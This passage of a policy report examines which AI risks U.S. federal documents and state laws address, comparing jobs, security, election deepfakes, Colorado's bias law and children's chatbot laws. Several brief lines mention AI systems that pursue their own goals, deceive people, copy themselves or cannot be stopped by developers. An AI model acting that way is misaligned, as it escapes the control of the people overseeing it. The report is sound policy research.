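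Polls that ask whether people worry about AI and jobs measure problem status, the weakest of the three predictors. The search data has no obvious equivalent for AI, since most people who look up AI probably just want to use it. The Sierra Club result may apply best to AI, because unions already have members in every state who can press a legislator about layoffs. The groups that want safeguards on frontier AI had plenty of money in 2026, but buying ads doesn't necessarily bring constituents to a legislator's office.

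### What has changed since 2022

State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They introduced more than that in the first two weeks of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a total of over 1,000 for 2025. The 2021 emails were received best in states without an AI law, so the same emails would probably have less effect today. Legislators have also heard more about AI by now, and they hear about it from super PACs as well as think tanks.

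Jacobson and colleagues think the room for agreement between the parties is shrinking as lobbyists get better organized and proposals get tougher. This isn't obvious in Congress yet, since data centers were the only subject that clearly divided the parties on Newsweek's scorecard.

Recent surveys of legislators are small. *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (Axios, 2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered in March 2026. Four of them (10 percent) said they saw AI primarily as a matter of job displacement, while most saw it as a way to save time. The other 36 may still expect job losses, but the result suggests that they did not yet share the public's main worry about AI.

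The Ohio legislators split by party on who should regulate AI. Judging by the percentages, 11 of the 15 Democrats wanted the federal government to do it, compared with 7 of the 25 Republicans. Ten Republicans preferred the state, despite President Trump's order against state AI laws.

Congressional aides were less divided on that question. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, which first published the survey, reports that 37 percent wanted only federal rules and that the two parties' aides held unusually similar views.

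Aides are divided by party over layoffs. In Punchbowl News' survey of 85 senior aides, *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 95 percent of Democrats were concerned that layoffs at large companies would continue and spread, compared with 56 percent of Republicans. The question did not mention AI, and the gap may have more to do with who was in the White House. In the same survey, 98 percent of Democrats expected a weaker economy in a year, compared with 35 percent of Republicans. Aides who connect AI with layoffs may well divide by party over AI too.

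Legislators' staff now also get information from AI, which was hardly available as a source when Schiff collected his data. In a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, 27 percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An aide who asks a chatbot what voters think about AI may get a fair summary of public opinion, but a researcher who compares tweets would not see that exchange.

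These surveys don't show which AI risk a legislator would act on first, or whether constituents influenced that choice. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the 2021 email experiment with one story about a laid-off worker and another about an AI agent that its developers could not stop.

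## Which AI risks the bill record covers

The documents that legislators and agencies have written give some idea of which AI risks get their attention. Nearly half of the federal documents mention the security of AI systems, while only about 1 in 20 mentions threats to jobs and about 1 in 20 mentions AI that pursues its own goals. In the states, the ranking of risks depends a lot on who does the counting.

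### Scoring 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 24 risks each of 684 federal documents on AI covers, and in how much detail. The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. AGORA contains most federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, both proposed and enacted, along with most executive orders and some agency documents.

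The archive includes only documents that deal directly with AI. It usually excludes general laws, even those that apply to AI, so it would not include an ordinary law requiring notice of mass layoffs, although such a law protects people who lose their jobs to software. The last major activity on each document, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026, so the sample ends before most of the midterm campaign.

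A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score every document on every risk:

| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | No mention of the risk |
| 2 (minimal) | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3 (good) | Specific measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph |

A document has to address the risk itself to score above 1. A bill that sets up an AI oversight board, for example, doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail. By the same rule, a bill that pays for AI training but never mentions lost jobs should score 1 on jobs, even if its sponsor had layoffs in mind.

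### Breadth and depth

For breadth, a score of 2 or 3 counts as a mention. For depth, only a 3 counts as detailed treatment. The category closest to the jobs frame is "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which includes the automation of jobs. In the appendix, Hung and colleagues list 29 documents that mention it briefly and 7 that treat it in detail:

breadth = (29 + 7) / 684 = 5.3%

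depth = 7 / 36 = 19.4%

Multiplying the two gives 1.0 percent, which is the share of all 684 documents that contain detailed measures against this risk. The same arithmetic for other risks gives:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
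| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
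| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

Documents can mention several risks, so the breadth figures add up to more than 100 percent.

Many documents mention system security, but relatively few of those set out specific measures. Discrimination comes up about a quarter as often, but documents that mention it are nearly twice as likely to set out specific measures. For every risk, at most half of the documents that mention it do so, and most mentions of any AI risk are only a few sentences long.

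"Devaluation of human effort" is the risk that AI will reproduce art, writing or code so cheaply that it destabilizes industries that depend on human work. No federal document covers it in detail, but in the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, copyright and creative work were the largest topic among calls for regulation. Part of the difference may come from the rubric, since a bill about who owns training data could protect artists without mentioning this risk.

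No category covers only loss of control. "AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest match, but "dangerous capabilities" also covers AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, along with systems that help people build weapons. Between 123 and 161 documents mention a risk from at least one of these two categories, depending on how many mention both. An unknown number of those documents are only about misuse by people.

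The count in the cyberattack row may be wrong because the appendix swaps the definition of cyberattacks and weapons with that of fraud and scams. If the category names are wrong and the definitions are right, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, not 112.

Classification errors could also easily distort the small counts. The MIT researchers chose the language model after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, models tend to label documents as covering risks they don't really cover. Ten false mentions would make up more than a quarter of the documents counted for AI pursuing its own goals, but only 3 percent of those counted for system security. A note in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* about an older version of the data also says the model misapplied the category "governance failure", so the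 count of 267 documents for that category isn't reliable.

Such errors are far too small to explain the gap between system security and jobs. The counts for jobs and for AI pursuing its own goals differ by only two documents, which is too few to treat as a gap.

### Why security comes up more often than jobs

Hung and colleagues found that federal documents address security and robustness more often than most social and economic risks, even though most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. They suggest that questions about who gains and who loses are harder to agree on. Regulators also already know how to write rules for privacy and computer security.

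The main exception among the economic risks is "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. It comes up in 251 documents, though only 16 percent of those cover it in detail.

A more mundane explanation is that the federal documents are largely about the government itself. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents and the rest of public administration in 392, and these are the only two of 14 sectors with a depth above 60 percent. An agency that buys AI software has to worry about hackers and whether the software works, whatever voters think. A rule to keep intruders out of an Army chatbot would count under system security, although it does nothing about a developer losing control of a frontier model. The 48.5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Congress takes the gravest risks.

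The second half of the research supports this explanation. In an earlier project, 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5, over several anonymous rounds. Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted from each one the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For instance, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a 5, which becomes 1 when rescaled. Only 20 percent of documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all the risks, finance had the largest gap and public administration had one of the smallest.

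A share of documents and an expert's rating measure different things, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of a gap between them means little and only the ranking of sectors is useful. Banks and hospitals are also covered by many regulations that never mention AI. But if documents mostly followed expert opinion about danger, finance would not rank last.

The sample's January 2026 end date probably matters too. Pessimism about jobs has risen sharply since the spring of 2025, so many bills written in response would come too late to be included.

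The federal documents up to that point offer little support for the idea that attention to jobs crowded out attention to loss of control, at least in its simplest form. Only 36 documents mention jobs, so the topic can hardly have had that effect.

### What mixing bills and laws hides

A law, an executive order and a bill that no committee looked at each count as one document. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of attention. The published counts don't show how many of the seven documents that treat job quality in detail, or of the ten on AI pursuing its own goals, are laws and how many are dead bills.

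Counting bills and laws together could distort the ranking of AI risks as well as the totals. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data on Congress, public concern about labor was associated with more labor bills but slightly fewer labor laws. If AI follows that pattern, a combined count will make jobs look more prominent in federal law than they are. It could make defense look less prominent than it is, because Congress passes a large defense bill every year and members can attach AI provisions to it.

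The archive also has entries for single sections of laws. One section, from a flood-forecasting act, lists AI as a possible research topic for National Weather Service fellows. It was enacted 664 days after it was proposed, and it counts as one entry, the same as a presidential order on AI safety.

Researchers could fix part of this fairly easily because the MIT project also coded each document's legislative status, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). But so few documents cover jobs or loss of control that researchers might not be able to learn much about either from the enacted ones.

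### State bills grew faster than state laws

State trackers do report bills and laws separately. The most widely quoted totals are in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from a firm that tracks bills for hundreds of clients:

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws per 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0 |

The number of bills rose by 90 percent and the number of laws by 46 percent. MultiState defines "AI-related" very broadly, including self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and money for AI education. It also counts matching bills in New York's two chambers as two bills when legislators introduce them but as one when they pass, which slightly understates the success rate.

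MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* divides 144 of the 2025 laws by what they require:

| What the law does | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Puts duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Contains no duties, for example sets up a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Puts duties only on government | 22 | 15% |

Two of the 28 laws with private-sector duties are the frontier safety laws in California and New York. None of the 28 seems to be mainly about jobs. An earlier list, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), describes 26 such laws. They deal with chatbots, health care, sexual deepfakes, pricing software, schools, utilities and access to human customer service at food delivery companies, but the list has no employment category. The public grew more worried about work that year, but states enacted no comparable law on replacing workers.

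### Which subjects survive the legislature

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) used a much narrower sample of 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Gluck, Do and Rice work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data and AI policy. Bills on employment made up 9.6 percent of the sample, and bills on frontier models 2.9 percent. By the fall, 20 of the bills had passed both chambers.

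The percentages seem to be shares of about 239 subject labels, since some bills have more than one. (One bill would be 0.5 percent of 210, but the smallest category is 0.4 percent.) On that reading, the number of bills on each subject was roughly as follows:

| Subject | Bills introduced | Share of introduced | Bills passed | Share of the 20 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk automated decisions | 28 | 11.7% | 2 | 10% |
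| Generative AI | 26 | 10.9% | 3 | 15% |
| Employment | 23 | 9.6% | 1 | 5% |
| Health | 21 | 8.8% | 5 | 25% |
| Chatbots | 9 | 3.8% | 5 | 25% |
| Frontier models | 7 | 2.9% | 2 | 10% |

One law on mental health chatbots appears in two rows.

Legislators introduced about three times as many bills on employment as on frontier models, but passed only one employment bill and two frontier bills. Both frontier bills became law. The employment bill, which would have regulated software that makes decisions about workers, was still waiting for the California governor's signature. It doesn't appear on MultiState's November list, so the sample includes no employment law.

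Two laws are weak evidence that frontier bills do well. California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier safety bill in 2024, and a second veto would have halved the success rate. The employment result is somewhat firmer, because it is harder to attribute the failure of 22 of about 23 bills to one governor.

The "frontier models" category also leaves out some relevant bills. Another 5.4 percent of the labels Gluck and colleagues assigned were "AI safety", which includes safety testing and whistleblower protection. Together, the two categories make up 8.3 percent of labels, close to the share for employment, though some bills may carry both safety labels.

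Whether a bill passed also depended on who introduced it and where. Republicans sponsored 24.8 percent of the bills introduced and 40.5 percent of those enacted, including bills on government's own use of AI, so their bills were about twice as likely to pass as other bills. Democrats wrote proportionally more of the bills about particular uses of AI, which include employment. According to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), New York considered 76 bills on the five most common AI subjects in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. A subject popular with New York legislators will therefore make up a larger share of bills than of laws, even if nobody objects to that subject in particular.

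### The 2026 figures so far

Full-year totals for 2026 are not yet available. The best count of laws is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in that full year. If states enact the same share of the year's laws after July 1 as they did in 2025, the 2026 total would be about 143.

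The number of bills, meanwhile, kept growing. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 in 45 states. Engine and Babwah Brennen may define AI bills differently, so their figures can't be combined into a reliable success rate. Still, with more bills and probably fewer laws, the average bill's chance of passing has likely fallen.

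Chatbots were the most active subject. Babwah Brennen counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 laws, eight of the laws in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. The bills make up about 7 percent of Engine's total, and the laws 13 percent of those enacted by July. Babwah Brennen counts data centers separately, with 28 laws by July, up from 27 a year earlier.

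Bills on frontier models remained a small category. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states where legislators had introduced bills on catastrophic risks early in the year. Illinois passed one that requires outside audits. Sources disagree on whether Connecticut passed another. Engine describes Connecticut's new law as regulating frontier developers, but Babwah Brennen says that it took only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York laws.

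None of these sources gives a 2026 total for jobs. Babwah Brennen says the laws shifted toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection, and thinks federal pressure may have contributed. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made exceptions for child safety and data centers, so legislators could write laws on those subjects with less fear of a lawsuit. The order may have shaped the mix of laws as much as what voters said. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also highlights safety rules, chatbots and digital replicas in its year-end overview, but the announcement of the overview gives no totals (CCIA, 2026).

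### How definitions change the ranking

For 2025, the number of AI laws ranges from 20 to 159 depending on the tracker:

| Tracker | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | Share of bills on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | – |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | 1,033 | about 100 | 4.8% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 (passed both chambers) | 9.6% |
| Babwah Brennen | – | 159 | – |

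Gluck and colleagues report the bill figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a membership body for state legislators and their staff. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa report the number of laws from the same list of bills. Labor and employment bills make up 4.8 percent of the list, half their share of the narrower sample. But the list has about 50 of them, roughly twice as many as the sample.

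Neither percentage measures how much legislators did about layoffs. The employment category in the narrower sample covers hiring software and employee monitoring, which mostly belong under bias or surveillance. Gluck and colleagues left out bills on workforce training because they seldom put duties on companies, yet training is what politicians most often offer people who might lose their jobs to AI. Their sample also leaves out bills on elections and criminal law, which include most bills on deepfakes.

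Some laws that address jobs are counted under other categories. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa describe a New York law that makes state agencies disclose their AI tools and keeps those tools from displacing employees. It counts as public-sector governance, which was the most common theme, with 223 bills, in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026). That paper sorted the National Conference's bills by subject, and jobs was not among the five most common themes.

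Definitions of a deepfake bill can differ widely. The University of Florida team found 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes in 2025, while MultiState found 67 deepfake laws. States can't have passed more laws than they had bills, so the definitions must differ. The Florida team has separate themes for child safety and labeling, and may have put bills that ban fake sexual images of minors or require labels on fake campaign videos there instead. Counts of chatbot bills also differ. The Free State Foundation reported 22 in March 2026, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 early in the same session.

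Even "private-sector bill" has several meanings. The National Conference counted 589 such bills in 2025, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, but Gluck and colleagues found 295 bills on its list that would put obligations on industry.

The choice of which bills to count matters in politics because people can pick the number that suits them. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that the states were taking fifty different approaches and needed a single federal rule. The Institute for Family Studies replied with MultiState's November 2025 count, which showed that states had enacted only 136 of 1,136 bills.

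## Laws that followed worries about misinformation, bias and children

State legislators passed laws about fake campaign videos, biased software and children's chatbots while passing almost nothing about AI replacing workers. By mid-2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates), and 14 states had enacted chatbot laws that year. Colorado passed the most ambitious law on bias, but it never took effect. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what helps a worry about AI become law.

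### Election deepfakes

In 2018, U.S. senators first considered bills that mentioned deepfakes, and state legislators introduced their own a year later, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. California and Texas enacted laws in 2019, but most of the other states waited until 2024 or later, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). By then, the robocall in Joe Biden's voice had given legislators an easily understood example. The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants such laws, records support from both parties in every state that passed one.

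Most of these laws require little. In 28 of the 31 states, a fake ad can run if it carries a warning that AI made or altered it. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some fakes even with a warning, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon's law as a ban too. Many of the laws apply only in the 90 days before an election. They typically exempt news organizations, platforms and obvious satire, so the companies with the best lobbyists had little reason to oppose them.

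The serious opposition came later, in court. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom responded to a parody with a cloned voice by writing that such manipulation "should be illegal", and that California passed two laws that year. One required large platforms to block deceptive election content, and Elon Musk's company X sued. Judge John Mendez struck that law down in August 2025 because federal law preempted all of it, according to *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos* (Adams, 2025).

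The other California law let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue over it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but ruled that the law restricted more speech than necessary. He also considered it viewpoint discrimination, because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not those that could help one.

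A federal court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, after the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a local humorist sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's decision in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the law made it a petty misdemeanor to recklessly spread deceptive election media. A video was exempt if it carried a disclaimer, which tends to weaken satire, from start to finish in letters as large as any other text on the screen.

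Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in place during a lawsuit against it. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the ban but waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, and an appeals court held the delay against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Because the ruling was about timing, it doesn't mean the ban is constitutional.

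Congress has discussed AI in elections for years without setting a national standard, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). The deepfake law it did pass, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including fakes, within 48 hours.

The state laws did not keep deepfakes out of the 2026 campaign. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blamed the patchwork of state rules for the many ads that didn't disclose their use of AI. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

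Labels on AI-generated ads may not help much even when campaigns use them. An ad in Kentucky opened by disclosing that it was satire made with AI, then showed Representative Thomas Massie on romantic outings with two Democratic congresswomen. In Texas, a Republican group paid six figures for a campaign with a fake James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, singing in a dress. Viewers could probably tell that the song was fake, so they would have learned little from a warning. Both examples come from the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

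### Did candidates write these laws to protect themselves?

The laws seem to reflect legislators' own interests as candidates. Hawaii's law let candidates sue for damages if a fake depicted them and seek a court order if a fake was likely to injure them. California's law let candidates post deceptive fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, an option other people had only if they were joking.

Self-interest can't explain the timing, though. Legislators had as much to lose from a convincing fake in 2019 as in 2024, yet only a few states acted before the technology improved and the New Hampshire robocall made the news. Self-interest also can't explain why Congress has no law on election deepfakes, since its members are candidates too and the whole House faces voters every two years.

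Candidates also have mixed interests, because a candidate who fears a rival's deepfake may want to make one. A label requirement suits such candidates because it restrains everyone a little but still lets them use deepfakes.

Another Minnesota law suggests that self-interest isn't necessary either. In 2026 the state banned AI "nudification" software, which turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, according to *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Some politicians have been victims of such images, but the attorney general stressed sexual abuse material involving children when arguing for the ban. If legislators agree this readily on a harm that mostly happens to other people, fear for their own campaigns probably sped up the deepfake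 laws but wasn't essential to them.

That fear may now divide the parties. House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. Republicans in Congress may see such a bill as an attack on their party's advertising, especially after the Talarico ad. However, Axios found candidates across the political spectrum using AI.

### Colorado's law on biased decisions

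Colorado legislators took up bias in 2024 because they worried that software was turning people down for jobs, loans and homes because of their race, sex, age or disability, without anybody noticing. They had no specific incident, such as a robocall, to cite. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez went ahead alone. He told colleagues that the bill was "scary policy because we are in scary times with technology", as The Sum & Substance reported in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

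The law, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered "high-risk" AI used in important decisions about people. Its main requirement was that developers and the organizations using their software take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. To show reasonable care, an employer with an AI hiring tool would have assessed the tool's impact, reviewed the tool every year, told applicants about it, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human where technically feasible. An employer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

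Business groups objected to the bill's paperwork and breadth. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, urged a veto, arguing that extensive disclosure requirements would stifle innovation. The Colorado Technology Association told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the definition of AI could cover all software. It also pointed out that applicants can't see whether discrimination caused a rejection, so they might appeal any decision they disliked. Legislators had passed the bill within a month of its introduction, which somewhat supported the complaint that it was rushed.

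Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations". He feared a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, and asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. The attorney general's office worried instead that the bill contained too few guardrails.

Legislators failed to amend the law in 2025. In a special session that August, they moved its start date to June 30, 2026. Polis then gathered a working group from technology companies, hospitals, schools, small businesses and consumer groups, and the group unanimously backed a replacement in March 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI bills.

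A lawsuit put more pressure on legislators. Musk's AI company xAI sued in April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Rodriguez introduced the replacement bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
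|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Yes | No |
| Telling people about the software | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of a decision against them |
| Human review of a decision against someone | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, on request |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
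| Final House vote | 41–22 | 57–6 |
| Final Senate vote | 28–7 | 34–1 |

The 2026 column draws on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, criticized the long list of exempt industries and the loss of the safety and testing rules.

Colorado's civil rights groups were more accepting. At the Senate committee hearing, the state's American Civil Liberties Union and a disability rights coalition supported the replacement, as did the Colorado Technology Association. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union wanted changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists nobody who testified against the bill. The rights groups may have preferred a weak law to one that a court had already blocked.

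The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation to comply. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that, as of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

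### Why bias split the parties

The disagreement was partly about what discrimination means. Suppose a hiring tool never sees applicants' race but favors people who live near the office, and therefore rejects more Black applicants than white ones. Supporters of the 2024 law considered that a harm the employer should prevent. The Justice Department (2026) argued that requiring companies to prevent such unintended effects violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected to an exemption for software meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, said such laws force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology."

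Americans had had that argument about hiring and college admissions for decades, so once a bill on software depended on it, members of both parties knew which side they were on. Jacobson and colleagues' work on polarization would predict this. Idaho's legislators had avoided the same fight in 2019 by turning a bill about racial bias into one about secrecy.

The two Colorado votes seem to show the same thing, though the comparison is imperfect. The bills had the same subject and lead sponsor, but the replacement dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. It also repealed the 2024 law, so a Republican who wanted no regulation at all had a good reason to vote for it.

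Party explains only part of the opposition. Six House Democrats voted against the 2024 bill. The governors who did the most to slow such laws down, in Colorado and Connecticut, were also Democrats, and both worried about the effect on business. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, even supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Bias bills drew objections from conservatives over race and from pro-business Democrats over cost.

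The retreat went well beyond Colorado. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. New York's Senate did pass a Colorado-style bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June. Virginia, whose governor had vetoed a high-risk AI bill in 2025, settled for a study, according to Engine.

### Chatbots and children

In 2026, Colorado legislators removed most of the state's bias law and passed a chatbot safety law. People talk to companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and the fear is that these programs draw children into sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing alone doesn't prove that a chatbot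 caused the girl's death, but legislators can grasp a story like this more quickly than an impact assessment for a mortgage algorithm.

California and New York, both under full Democratic control, enacted the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. Fourteen more states followed in 2026. The rates were similar for both parties, with laws enacted in 8 of the 23 states under full Republican control (35 percent) and 6 of the 16 under full Democratic control (38 percent).

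Most of the new laws build on the California and New York ones. A company must warn users that the chatbot isn't human, and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Beyond that, states differ a great deal:

| State | What its legislature passed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington | Chatbots must identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm |
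| Oregon | Individuals can sue chatbot companies |
| Georgia | Rules also cover chatbots built into other products |
| New York | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| Tennessee | Felony penalties for knowingly training AI to do certain things, such as provide emotional support |

The New York entry comes from Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), which reports that legislators passed the bill unanimously. The other entries come from Engine, which represents startups and has an interest in making the laws sound harsh. But a law that can send people to prison over how they train a model is still severe. Evidently, a bill for a popular cause can pass with a penalty that would have defeated a bill on bias.

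The parties disagree about how to protect children. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight. The disagreement was a small obstacle in states where one party controlled the whole state government, because that party could write the version it liked.

Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a joint bill on chatbots in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). That summer, a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals after the House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless", as Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

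Critics of these laws mostly accept their purpose. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warned against "moral panic" and argued that age checks and bans had already failed on social media, but supported parental controls and targeted safeguards. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objected to a federal bill on behalf of a civil liberties group. McQue reported that Google helped write state bills while seeking wording that would exempt some of its main products. Few legislators want to defend a vote against children's safety, so a company that expects to lose has good reason to bargain over definitions.

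### Four features that seem to help

The cases differ on four features that could plausibly affect a bill's chances:

| | Election deepfakes | Bias (Colorado, 2024) | Chatbots and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes, usually a candidate | Rarely, since rejected applicants seldom learn why | Yes, children and their parents |
| Narrow remedy | Yes, mostly a label | No | Usually |
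| Organized opposition | Weak in legislatures, stronger in court | Strong | Companies mostly sought exemptions |
| Fit with both parties' themes | Yes | Mainly the Democrats' | Yes |
| Outcome | Laws in 31 states, blocked in two | Replaced before it took effect | 14 states in 2026 |

CAID reached similar conclusions in its review of Colorado's AI bills from 2021 to early 2026. The bills that became law tended to address well-defined harms with identifiable victims, rely on existing law, have sponsors from both parties, and face no large industry campaign. Colorado's three deepfake laws fit that description.

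Colorado's bills on pricing algorithms suggest that sympathetic victims aren't enough to get a bill enacted. In 2024 and 2025, legislators tried to stop landlords from using shared software to coordinate rents. Many voters rent, but the property and software industries opposed the bills. The first failed, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed the second as too broad.

Three cases can't show which of the four features matters most, particularly when deepfakes and chatbots are alike on nearly all of them. It is also easy to pick out helpful features when you already know which laws passed. A fifth factor could explain part of the record: President Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety but not for bias. However, the first two chatbot laws came before the order, so it can't explain them.

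None of these features protects a law from lawsuits. Musk's companies have sued over laws on election deepfakes in California and Minnesota, bias in Colorado, and nudification in Minnesota. All but one of the Minnesota legislators who voted on the nudification ban supported it.

### What this predicts for jobs and for loss of control

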